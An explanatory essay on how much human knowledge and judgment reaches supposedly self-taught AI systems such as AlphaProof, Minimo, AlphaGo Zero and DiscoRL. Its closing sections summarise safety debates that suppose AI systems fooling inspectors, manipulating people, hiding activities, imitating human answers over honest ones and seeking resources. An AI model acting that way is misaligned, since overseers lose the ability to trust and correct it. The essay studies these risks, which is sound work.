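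In 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example all the pairs of numbers that meet some condition. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers after receiving a set of examples written by people, according to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Wieser (2025) started. AlphaProof also trained on variations of the contest problems while trying to solve them.

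| Stage | What came from people | What came from AlphaProof's own search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Text for pretraining, and written proofs | Nothing |
| Practice problems | About 1 million problems, which Gemini translated | Nothing |
| Practice proofs | Lean and Mathlib | Proofs and disproofs of the translated statements |
| Contest problems | Statements translated by hand | Training on variations of the problems |
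| Contest answers | Handwritten examples for Gemini, which guessed the answers | Proofs that the right answers were right |

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems needed up to three days for some problems.

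*Mathematics and Machine Creativity* (2024) argues that the result may be overestimated because people did the translation. This is a fair objection when comparing AlphaProof with the contestants, who had to interpret the questions themselves. As a source of AlphaProof's knowledge, however, the translation of six problems matters much less than the pretraining and the million practice problems. Those problems gave AlphaProof a curriculum, from easy to hard, that people had built up over many years of setting exercises. DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

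AlphaProof is therefore much closer to AlphaStar, which started from human games, than to AlphaZero. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, which also learned from human text, solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes some as minor and others as already solved.

### Minimo: making up its own problems

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tried to do without both human text and human practice problems. Their system, Minimo, is a small language model with about 8.5 million weights, all random at the start. It receives the axioms of one area of mathematics, written for a proof assistant called Peano, and repeats four steps:

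1. It generates 200 conjectures. At each point in a statement, a filter permits only symbols that could lead to a well-formed one, so even an untrained model produces grammatical mathematics, though much of it is false.
2. It searches for a proof of each conjecture, using the same network to guide a tree search.
3. It measures how hard each proved statement was by how improbable the network found the proof. If the network gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole proof has a probability of 0.01. Minimo labels the least probable tenth of the proofs "hard" and the most probable half "trivial".
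4. It trains on the results, both to find proofs and to produce more conjectures that are hard but provable.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures. To learn from failed searches as well, it looks for other statements they proved along the way and treats each one as if it had been the goal. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3. When Poesia and colleagues removed this step, training drifted towards easy conjectures. In arithmetic, Minimo often conjectured 0 = 0 with irrelevant assumptions added.

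They ran five rounds in each of three areas. The proofs that Minimo found for its own conjectures grew longer in all of them:

| Area | Average length in steps, early and late | Longest proof in steps, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic (reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if") | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |

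Longer proofs are weak evidence of progress, because a program can lengthen a proof by padding the statement. Minimo sometimes did this, for example in its longest proof about groups. A group is a collection of objects with an operation for combining them, such as the rotations of a square. The proof was for the statement that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Most of this formula is padding, because e is the element that changes nothing when combined with another.

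Poesia and colleagues therefore also tested Minimo on theorems that people had considered worth stating. They took 30 from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Minimo never trained on these theorems, but it proved more of them as training went on. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, while a proof written by a person took 7.

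This is better evidence that Minimo had learned something general, and the test didn't affect the training. But it measures progress only in the direction that people took. A system that developed a deep theory unlike anything in Kleene's book might score no better than one that had learned nothing.

Minimo's axiom files also specify how the search should use most of the rules. For example, it should apply induction backwards from the goal and use the rules of addition to simplify expressions. Poesia and colleagues also chose the three areas. Their axioms for groups include the rule that a·b = b·a, which holds in only some groups, so Minimo covered a narrower subject than general group theory.

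### Systems that build their own lemma libraries

Minimo starts every proof from the axioms because it can't save a theorem and cite it later. Poesia and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation, since a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Several later systems build a library as they go.

Ota and colleagues' agent works in propositional logic with three axioms, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

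- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Its only rule derives Y from X and X → Y. Even proving A → A takes three uses of the axioms and two of the rule, so lemmas soon become valuable. The agent saves every theorem that it reaches, practises proving these theorems again, and after each round adds some of them to its library. It first discards theorems that are special cases of others. Among the rest, it prefers those that it has trouble proving again, with its chance of success estimated as

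(m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of attempts and m the number of successes. A theorem that it proved once in eight attempts gets 2/10, or 0.2, and has priority over one that it proved seven times, which gets 0.8. Storing the harder one replaces a proof that the agent often misses with a single step.

After six rounds the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems and stored 38 of them as lemmas. It had proved 30% of the same 30 Kleene theorems, compared with about 23% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison favours the agent, which made about 1.2 million short searches, while GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem. A more informative result is that GPT-5 proved more of the theorems when Ota and colleagues gave it the agent's lemmas. One of the lemmas that helped was

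(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

which isn't among Kleene's theorems and has no obvious use. This suggests that a useful lemma doesn't have to be one that people would have chosen, at least in this very small logic. People did still decide how many lemmas to keep in each round.

*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (2025) adds a library to Minimo's loop. The library keeps theorems that later proofs reuse or that make other proofs more probable. Neither criterion depends on human taste, but Ota and colleagues note that the study also asked a language model whether the theorems seemed useful, which brings human judgment into the evaluation.

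Other projects rely on language models throughout, so they are not free of human data. *DreamProver* (2026) alternates between proving theorems and condensing the intermediate results into general lemmas. *MathlibLemma* (2026) generates facts that mathematicians take for granted but nobody has added to Mathlib. Rothgang also describes Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib and follows its approach.

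A system's library can grow without the system using what it has learned. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two earlier systems, including LEGO-Prover, that were reported to perform better because they built libraries of this kind, and found that the systems hardly ever reused anything. DreamProver removes unused lemmas, which should help, but this alone can't ensure that the remaining ones contribute much to its proofs.

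### Is mathematics independent of people?

With Minimo, Poesia and colleagues set out to explore the Platonic view that mathematics is there to be discovered from its axioms. If a theorem follows from certain axioms, it follows for any mathematician, human or not. But they also point out that mathematics differs from chess and Go, whose rules determine who has won. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statements are worth proving. Someone has to decide that, just as someone has to decide which tasks are interesting in open-ended search.

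Two studies from 2026 provide evidence that the judgment isn't purely human. Both generate theorems from the three axioms that Ota and colleagues used, with no target and no training on human proofs. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, compared the output with 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from Metamath, another formal library. Simple enumeration with size limits produced 554 of them, and better methods added 180, for a total of 53%. One of these methods looks for lemmas that would shorten many of the proofs already generated.

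So more than half of the theorems people chose to record appear without anyone asking for them. However, Wernhard mainly measured how many of the human theorems appeared, not how many others appeared with them. A program that printed every short theorem would score well on this measure without distinguishing the ones that mattered.

In *Direct cognition problem*, Gromov and Evdokimov (2026) select theorems with a program that builds proofs from the axioms and keeps ten lemmas that many of those proofs could share. They tested the lemmas on 30 proofs from an outside catalogue that the program had not seen. The lemmas shortened all 30 and saved 90 of 412 steps, or 63 after subtracting the 27 steps needed to prove the lemmas. One lemma appeared in all five runs of the program, and it alone shortened 331 of 475 proofs of familiar theorems in another collection.

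This is the stronger evidence, because the program chose its lemmas without human proofs and they turned out to be useful in human proofs. It suggests that some lemmas are valuable because of how the logic works, so any mathematician with limited time and memory would have reason to name them. But all three projects start from axioms that human logicians devised, and different axioms might make other lemmas useful. Gromov and Evdokimov also chose the single-lemma test after seeing their main results.

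The evidence for independence covers lemmas in an elementary part of logic, but much of the human contribution to mathematics lies in its definitions. *The Age of Proofs is over* quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin, who put definitions ahead of even rigorous proof as a source of mathematical precision. Mathematicians defined groups in the 19th century after meeting the same pattern in work on equations, numbers and geometry. Another species that studied symmetry might well have arrived at the same definition, but one with different problems might have gone a long time without needing it.

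Neither Minimo nor Ota and colleagues' agent can test this, because neither invents definitions. Minimo was given the concept of a group along with its axioms, and Ota and colleagues' agent still has only "implies" and "not" after six rounds. A better test would give a program the axioms of a richer system, such as set theory, let it introduce its own concepts, and keep those that shortened its proofs. Researchers could then see whether prime numbers and groups were among them. The result would still depend partly on which statements a person or a rule had chosen for the program to prove, because a concept can shorten only the proofs the program attempts.

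## Tuning, selection and testing as routes for human judgment

The training run a paper describes is usually the last of many. Researchers train a version, study the results, change something and train again, discarding the versions that do badly. During a run, the program can learn from its own experience without human help and still depend on what people learned from earlier runs.

Human judgment shaped AlphaGo Zero before its training began. Silver and colleagues took the network design and training settings from research on image recognition. They also trained a preliminary network and used an optimisation program to find the search settings with which it played best. For the 40-day run, which started with random weights and produced the strongest version, they chose the search settings by repeating the optimisation with the network from the three-day run. They wrote that training ran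 "autonomously without human intervention", which is true of each run once it had started.

### How DeepMind tuned AlphaGo

DeepMind had already used this kind of optimisation on the original AlphaGo. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes tuning between 3 and 10 settings at a time. These included how much the search explored and how it combined the value network's estimate of a position with the result of a roll-out, in which the program quickly plays the game to the end and records who wins.

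At first the team tested one setting at a time. For each value, the program played 1,000 games against a fixed version of itself, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the win rate for untested combinations of settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then tests the combination with the greatest expected improvement. Because the model pools evidence from many tests, 50 games per test were enough, even though chance typically moves the win rate over 50 games by about 7 percentage points.

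| What the team tuned | Result |
|---|---|
| Search settings of two versions before the Lee Sedol match | Win rate against the untuned version rose from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4% (94 and 103 Elo points) |
| Division of thinking time between moves | Won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move |
| Four versions of the fast players that produced training games | Gained 129 to 300 Elo points |

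The paper's summary presents the 66.5% as the gain from tuning the whole program, but the detailed results link it to thinking time. The team passed the tuned settings on to the developers of each new version, so the gains accumulated. If both gains in the first row carried over in full, they would total 197 points, enough to win about 76% of games.

Tuning the fast players also affected what AlphaGo learned, because its networks trained on their games. These players had only about a quarter of a second per move, and their best settings were very different from those for match play. Chen and colleagues thought manual tuning would have been impractical.

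The experiments, which were run on programs that had learned from human games, also influenced the design of AlphaGo Zero. As AlphaGo improved, the optimiser gave more weight to the value network and less to roll-outs. This eventually led the team to drop roll-outs altogether, which made AlphaGo Zero's search simpler.

### How many bits a choice can carry

There is an upper limit to how much a person can pass on to a system just by choosing it from a list. If the list has N candidates, then

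I(chooser; chosen system | candidates) ≤ log₂ N

The left side is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much you can learn about one thing from another. Here it measures how much someone who already knew all the candidates could learn about the chooser from the chosen system. The limit holds because the choice has only N possible outcomes.

Choosing one of 1,000 configurations passes on at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, or about ten yes-or-no answers. Fifty such choices pass on at most 50 × 9.97 ≈ 498 bits, about as much as 62 characters of plain text can hold. If each choice is only whether to keep or discard a change, the limit is 50 bits.

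The real amount may be much smaller. AlphaGo's optimiser recommended the settings with the highest estimated win rate, so anyone who knew this rule and the test results could have predicted the choice. Seeing the choice would have told them almost nothing more about the engineers. A choice based on taste, such as which robot walks more naturally, reveals more because another person might have chosen differently.

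A few bits can still have a large effect. The sign of the piece-advantage term in Samuel's checkers program was a single bit, but reversing it would have made the program learn to lose its pieces.

The limit also does not cover the information in the candidates themselves. If a developer chooses between two books of chess openings for a program, the choice carries at most one bit, but either book could contain the results of thousands of human games.

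People often design new candidates after seeing how the old ones performed, which can pass on far more human judgment than choosing from a fixed list. For example, when tuning AlphaGo, Chen and colleagues wanted the balance between roll-outs and the value network to change during a game, but their first formula was hard to tune because two of its settings depended on each other. They noticed in a plot of the best combinations that all of them gave nearly the same balance around move 150, so they rewrote the formula around that move, which removed the problem. The optimiser could not have done this because it only adjusted the numbers in formulas that people gave it.

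An engineer who responds to a failed run by writing 1,000 characters of new code adds at most 8,000 bits in ordinary text storage. Code is repetitive, but even if it compressed to a quarter of that size, it would hold about four times as much information as the fifty choices from 1,000 candidates. The repeated "surgery" on OpenAI Five's network passed on human knowledge in this way. The log₂ N limit is therefore much less useful for assessing redesign than for assessing automatic tuning.

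### When repeated testing spoils the test

Choices based on test results also pass information from the test to the system. Researchers normally keep some data out of training to check whether what a system has learned applies to new data. If they use the results to decide what to try next, later versions are no longer independent of the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) names hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of this.

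Their analysis uses the same kind of counting. If all the feedback from earlier tests fits into k bits, it can have at most 2ᵏ different values, and the chance of a misleading result rises by at most that factor. Suppose any version fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly good score. After ten bits of feedback, the chance for the next version is at most about one in a thousand. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a related guarantee by Russo and Zou that uses mutual information directly.

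Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a test set. They then looked for numbers that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them to predict it. No method could be right more than half the time on new examples, but the reported accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

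*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied the same problem in contests run by Kaggle, where public leaderboards rank entries by their scores on hidden answers. An entrant can submit many sets of random answers, keep those that score better than half, and combine them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, a rough calculation gives a score of about 57% after 400 submissions and 64% after 1,600, although the entrant has learned nothing about the subject. This overestimate grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

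Their remedy, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. The worst possible error then grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Repeated testing can badly mislead researchers, but it may do much less damage in real contests. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and found that scores on the public leaderboard differed from those on a separate test set by no more than chance would explain. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version is well ahead of the last one are in effect already using the Ladder.

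Unlike a fixed set of answers, a game can produce new test matches indefinitely, which averages out luck. However, developers can still fit a system to the games they use as tests. This matters little for a program that only has to play Go, but it matters more when a result is meant to show that a method is general. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi are better evidence of generality than its results in Go, because AlphaZero inherited search settings that DeepMind had tuned on Go.

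Research on Atari games is less careful about separating tuning from testing. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025), researchers once tuned their methods on five games and tested them on the others, but many now tune and test on the same games. The results then show how well a method plays games that people have already adjusted it to play. AdA's developers did something similar with their hand-written tasks.

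### Seeds, settings and benchmarks

Chance can also affect which version people keep. A random seed is a number that determines the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed significantly. A researcher comparing two methods could therefore report that one was better when only the seeds had made the difference. Some published studies had also reported only their best few runs.

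Design details had large effects too. With one popular algorithm, a simulated hopping robot scored 2,790 points when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Three published versions of another algorithm, all with the same network sizes, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running robot.

Newer work suggests that these problems continue. *CRAX* (2026) tested reinforcement learning methods with 20 seeds in eight environments and found that three seeds were too few to show which method was best. In two environments, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the post-training of language models, estimates that each version would need 16 runs to confirm a gain of 5 percentage points and about 99 to confirm a gain of 2 points.

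*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. In 92% of the combinations of method and dataset, results varied more between settings than between random seeds. This was partly because some settings were very bad. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal.

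The choice of tests also affected which method seemed best. When Omi and colleagues picked 10 to 15 datasets at random, a method other than the overall winner came first 20–25% of the time. By searching through random selections, they also found groups of 10 or 12 datasets that put either of two other methods clearly ahead. Their systems learned from recorded attempts, some of them by people, so these percentages may not apply to training without human data. But Castro found the same problem with Atari, where the selection of games could greatly change how two well-known algorithms compared.

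Some test conditions may be accidental. In Atari games with several lives, two common software libraries end a training episode when the player loses one life, while two others continue until the game is over. Castro found that this setting alone can greatly affect scores.

AlphaGo Zero's 100 wins in 100 games are far too many to result from a lucky choice of seed. These findings are more relevant to small improvements and to claims that removing some piece of human knowledge made no difference. A comparison based on a few runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

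### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Researchers can also automate part of the outer loop. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs an update rule, which determines how each experience changes the policy. People normally write this rule as an equation, as Tesauro did for TD-Gammon. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, a Google DeepMind team that included Silver reported that a machine had discovered a competitive rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain how their system, DiscoRL, works:

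1. A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the equation. It starts with random weights, so at first its updates are random too.
2. Many agents train at once, each in its own environment, and all of them use the same meta-network to update their policies.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform and calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them perform better.
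4. It makes that change and repeats the process. After discovery ends, the finished rule can train new agents in other environments.

The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others came to indicate how varied the agent's future actions would be.

DiscoRL automated the choice of what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. People still designed the meta-network and the discovery process. They also defined a good rule as one whose agents earned high rewards, and chose the environments for measuring those rewards.

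The rules that Oh and colleagues discovered improved as the number and variety of training environments increased. They discovered the first, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games, and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103. Because those collections could no longer serve as tests, they tested the new rule on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. It outperformed many existing algorithms. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had described a forerunner that was discovered using only toy environments but still worked to some extent on Atari.

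These results are good evidence that a useful update rule doesn't have to come from a human-written equation. They don't show that the rule is independent of human choices, since people made the games and selected them for training. That selection may also limit the rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that Disco103 succeeded on single-agent tasks. When two agents learn to cooperate, each one's progress changes what the other experiences, so a rule that works well for one agent may not suit a pair.

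A language model can also run the experiments. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to spacecraft control programs, tests them and uses the results to plan the next changes. Because a faster search also produces more lucky results, the system first measures how much scores vary between seeds, and later reruns the best candidates with new seeds. People make fewer of the decisions, but human text still influences them indirectly through the language model, as it does in Eureka.

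### Unreported failures and the decision to stop

Researchers usually publish little about their failed attempts. Marcus suspects that DeepMind left out a failed test of its Atari system on Go. This is only conjecture, but he is also concerned more generally that researchers try many designs and settings and publish only a few. He compares this with psychology and medicine, where unpublished negative results have made the published evidence unreliable, and recommends that researchers register experiments in advance and report the ones that fail.

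If 20 teams test a useless method and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get one. If only positive results are published, readers will think the method works. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a result as decisive as AlphaGo Zero's, but if failures went unreported, readers could still be unaware of how much human effort it took to find a design that worked, or how many other games the method could not learn.

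Unreported attempts raise the log₂ N limit only slightly. If a team tried ten times as many configurations as it reported, the final choice could carry only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits. Failed attempts matter much more if they led the team to redesign the system, which a list of final settings would not show.

People also decide when a project is finished, and beating humans is a natural place to stop. Castro argues that "superhuman" results have led researchers to focus on performance at the expense of understanding how their systems work. The human standard can also be narrow, since the usual human score for Atari comes from one tester. DeepMind continued past this point with AlphaGo Zero, training a 40-day version when the three-day version was already superhuman.

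Choosing when to stop training adds little human information to the system. The three-day run produced about 700 successive versions of the network, so choosing one of them could convey at most 9.5 bits. But stopping also leaves some experiments undone. For example, once OpenAI Five was superhuman, its developers kept the remaining scripts instead of testing how it would play without them.

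## Knowing a task and knowing human minds

A program's skill can depend on human choices even if the program contains no information about the people who made them. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it a search method, a network design and well-tuned settings, but none of these describes what people want, fear or tend to overlook. Some safety researchers think this lack of information about people is worth preserving. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for more work on AI systems that don't contain human models. They gave several reasons for caution about human models but did not consider their case decisive.

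### Why ignorance of people might be safer

Their main example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented cities and inspect the designs. They want a design that serves residents well, but with limited time and information they can only judge whether it looks good. A system that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that suit the inspectors better than the residents. If a system knows about transport but not about inspectors, a design that looks good is more likely to serve residents well.

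Suppose each of two systems produces 100 designs, and every good design passes inspection:

| | Good designs | Bad designs that pass | Share of passing designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a human model | 20 | 4 of 80 | 20/24 = 83% |
| With a human model | 40 | 30 of 60 | 40/70 = 57% |

In this invented case, the second system is the better designer, but its inspectors have less reason to trust the designs they approve. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as a loss of independence, because a model of humans raises the mutual information between the system's output and the judgment meant to check it. They compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests instead of the subject.

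Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. Developers who reject a flawed design and change the system until they like the results may select a system that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure than training, which pushes the system towards approval far more often. That seems right when developers only choose between finished versions, since a choice among N versions conveys at most log₂ N bits. It is less clear when they redesign the system after each inspection, because a redesign can convey much more.

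Another argument is that a programming error that gives a system the wrong goal may do more harm when the goal refers to human preferences. Reversing the reward in Samuel's checkers program would have made it very good at losing. A small example of the greater harm occurred when OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding error reversed the reward, so training rewarded the model for fluent text that would get low ratings. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

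Knowledge of people would also help a system manipulate them, hide its activities or find security flaws they are likely to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They expect a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Training without human data might therefore produce the kind of system they want, though it can't guarantee one.

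### What such a system would lose

A system that doesn't model human minds is less useful. A program can prove theorems without knowing what anybody wants, but Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to use such a skill to improve the future. People would have to translate their aims into precise tasks, and they often leave out things they care about. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform some tasks.

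One critic put this objection in terms of information. An AI system could have any of a vast number of goals, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of those remaining. Selecting the right goal takes many bits, so the most useful systems will be those that know a great deal about people. On this view, work on avoiding human models matters only if developers can accept losing much of that usefulness, for example because governments have agreed to restrict the most capable systems.

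Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that tasks which seem independent of people reveal some information about them. A transport system is meant for passengers, so its specification has to include some information about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer, especially if the designer chose it because it resembled a practical problem.

In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that avoiding human models is generally infeasible because every practical set of concepts is implicitly human. Quantum field theory might be an exception, but the reader was unsure even of that. A robot designed to avoid side effects, for example, needs a way to decide which changes count, since walking across a room moves countless air molecules. Any rule that ignores the molecules but counts a broken window reflects what people value.

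Another participant replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, not to be free of human concepts for its own sake. A definition that implies only fundamental physics is safe is wrong for that purpose. The first reader still saw a trade-off, because developers who try hard to reduce human modelling might end up with systems that do less of it, but in hidden ways that are harder to understand.

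The reply seems right about the aim. A robot that distinguishes windows from air molecules has learned a human preference, but not how to deceive a window's owner. The concern about hidden modelling is harder to dismiss, because a developer who believes a system has no human model may not look for one.

### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Garrabrant discussed the question in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more sceptical of the approach. Shah suggested treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task. A system that works on physics has little incentive to learn about people, even if people supply the feedback, while one in sales or marketing has a strong incentive to.

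Garrabrant pointed out that the feedback can matter too. If a person trains a system to solve physics problems by marking only the final answers, the marks depend almost entirely on physics. If the person also marks each step of the reasoning, the marks also depend on what that person finds clear, sensible or convincing, and the system can learn this too. Shah agreed, and had not fully appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but add only 1% in a marketing system, though he said he had made up these numbers.

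This distinction helps classify the systems in earlier sections. AlphaZero received feedback only on the results of its games, which a rule determined. The walking robot ANYmal received a reward for long steps as well as for following commands, so the feedback also reflected its designers' taste in how it walked. Formal mathematics is unusual because a proof checker can check every step without human input, but it checks only whether the step is valid. Anyone who also wanted elegant proofs would have to supply a standard of elegance.

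By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He now thought the important question was what an inspector could detect inside a system. An inspector may be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but may find it much harder to tell whether one thinking about people intends to help or manipulate them. If so, developers could enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more reliably than a ban on manipulation alone.

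The original essay described modelling people and manipulating them as very close together. A critic asked whether a police analyst should therefore avoid predicting which crimes detectives will solve, since a program that makes such predictions might be close to one that plans the perfect crime. Garrabrant's later argument also avoids this objection, because it requires only that a predictor and a manipulator would be hard to tell apart in a very capable system, not that a predictor is likely to turn into a manipulator.

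Avoiding human feedback has its own risk, because a system that has to discover how to reason without people guiding its steps may reason in ways that nobody understands. Shah also worried more about such a system as it became far more capable than people. If it had goals of its own and sought more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled them, and it might learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever. He thought there was a small but real chance that systems without human models could do enough, perhaps by advancing science and technology, to get humanity through the dangerous period. Shah thought training with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

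### Present, extractable and rewarded information

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. Information about people may be present in an environment. A learner with enough computing power and suitable background knowledge may be able to extract some of it. Training may then reward the learner for extracting it, or it may not. These come apart in practice:

| Environment | Information about people that is present | What it would take to extract it | Does training reward extracting it? |
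|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Players seem to like close contests | Other games for comparison, or some idea that players exist | No, because only the effect of the rules on winning matters |
| Minecraft, with rewards for finding a diamond | People use doors, beds, tools and villages | Some way to connect these objects with real people | Only where it helps in finding items |
| Driving simulator with realistic scripted pedestrians | How people behave near cars | Enough experience with the pedestrians | Yes, if collisions reduce the reward |
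| Human text | What people believe, want and say to each other | Enough text and a large network | Yes, because it helps to predict the next word |

Only the last column depends on the reward. If one program earned points for diamonds and another for trading with villagers, they could practise in the same Minecraft world and learn very different things about its villages. MuZero's training only pushes its model to represent what affects reward, value or the choice of moves.

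An environment can contain information about people's preferences even if nobody appears in it. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research by Shah and colleagues on using the preferences latent in the state of the world. Suppose a flower bed lies on the shortest path across a park, and a robot arrives after 100 people have crossed the park and finds the flowers undamaged. If people didn't care about flowers, each person might have had a 3% chance of trampling the bed, and the chance of finding it intact would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they did care, it would almost certainly be intact. If the robot initially considered these two possibilities equally likely, it should now be about 95% sure that people care about the flowers.

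The robot can draw this conclusion only because it already knows that people crossed the park, that trampling the flowers would have saved them time, and that people tend to act on their preferences. Without this knowledge, an intact flower bed is just a group of coloured objects to the robot. The inference also works only in a place where people have acted. In a procedurally generated park that nobody has visited, the flowers are intact because a program put them there, so they show at most what the programmer thought a park should look like.

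In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Paul Christiano (2021) considers whether developers could make an AI system safer by hiding information about people from it. A system trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a human would say, which earns the same reward whenever the human is right. If the system knew nothing about people, it would have no ready-made model of humans to use for this.

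Christiano doubted that the hiding would work. Human-made objects provide clues to how people think and which concepts they find natural. Training a system to answer people's questions provides more, since the expected answers show how people describe the world. He compared the approach to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret. The approach depends on a fixed set of facts staying hidden while the system that might discover them keeps improving. He preferred methods that would still be safe if the system understood both people and its own training.

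These objections apply less to a program that only plays Go, because nobody asks it questions and it has no human objects to study. They apply much more to something like Ineffable Intelligence's proposed superlearner, which is supposed to make discoveries that people can use. People would have to communicate with it, and each exchange would give it information about them.

### How much could the rules of Go reveal?

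For a program that learns only from Go, it is possible to put an upper limit on this information. The argument has two steps. First, calculation can't create information about people that wasn't in its inputs. Second, a set of rules can't convey more information than it takes to write the rules down. In symbols,

I(people; trained network) ≤ I(people; rules) ≤ length of the shortest program for the rules

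Here I is again mutual information, in bits. It is an average over many possible worlds with different people and different rules, so strictly the length on the right should be an average too. A closely related result holds for a single set of rules, with a small correction.

The rules of Go fit into about 1,000 characters of ordinary code, enough to describe the board, find connected groups of stones, remove captured ones, forbid repeated positions and count the score. At 8 bits per character, the rules contain at most about 8,000 bits of information, and the shortest possible program would be smaller.

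Playing more games doesn't raise the limit. The longest AlphaGo Zero run produced 29 million games. If they averaged 200 moves, a simple record of them would take about 50 billion bits. But anyone with the rules, the training program and the random numbers could generate the same games again, so the games contain no information about people beyond what those three already contain.

The limit depends on several assumptions:

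- The rules are the only route by which information about people reaches the network. In reality the network design, the training program and the tuning are also routes, and a complete limit would have to add their lengths.
- The programming language contains no relevant facts itself. In a language with a built-in command called "Go", the program would be one word long, but only because the language already contained the rules.
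- The random numbers have no connection with people.
- The learner starts without knowledge of people. A short clue can be much more useful to someone who already has an encyclopaedia, because it may be enough to pick out the right page.

The same calculation gives a sense of scale for other environments. The sizes below are round figures chosen for illustration, not measurements:

| What reaches the learner | Assumed size | Upper limit | What it contains about people |
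|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | 1,000 characters of code | 8,000 bits | A few preferences about games |
| Physics engine | 4 million characters of code | 32 million bits | Very little, apart from engineers' shortcuts |
| Minecraft | 50 megabytes of code and data | 400 million bits | Tools, doors, beds, farms, villages and trade |
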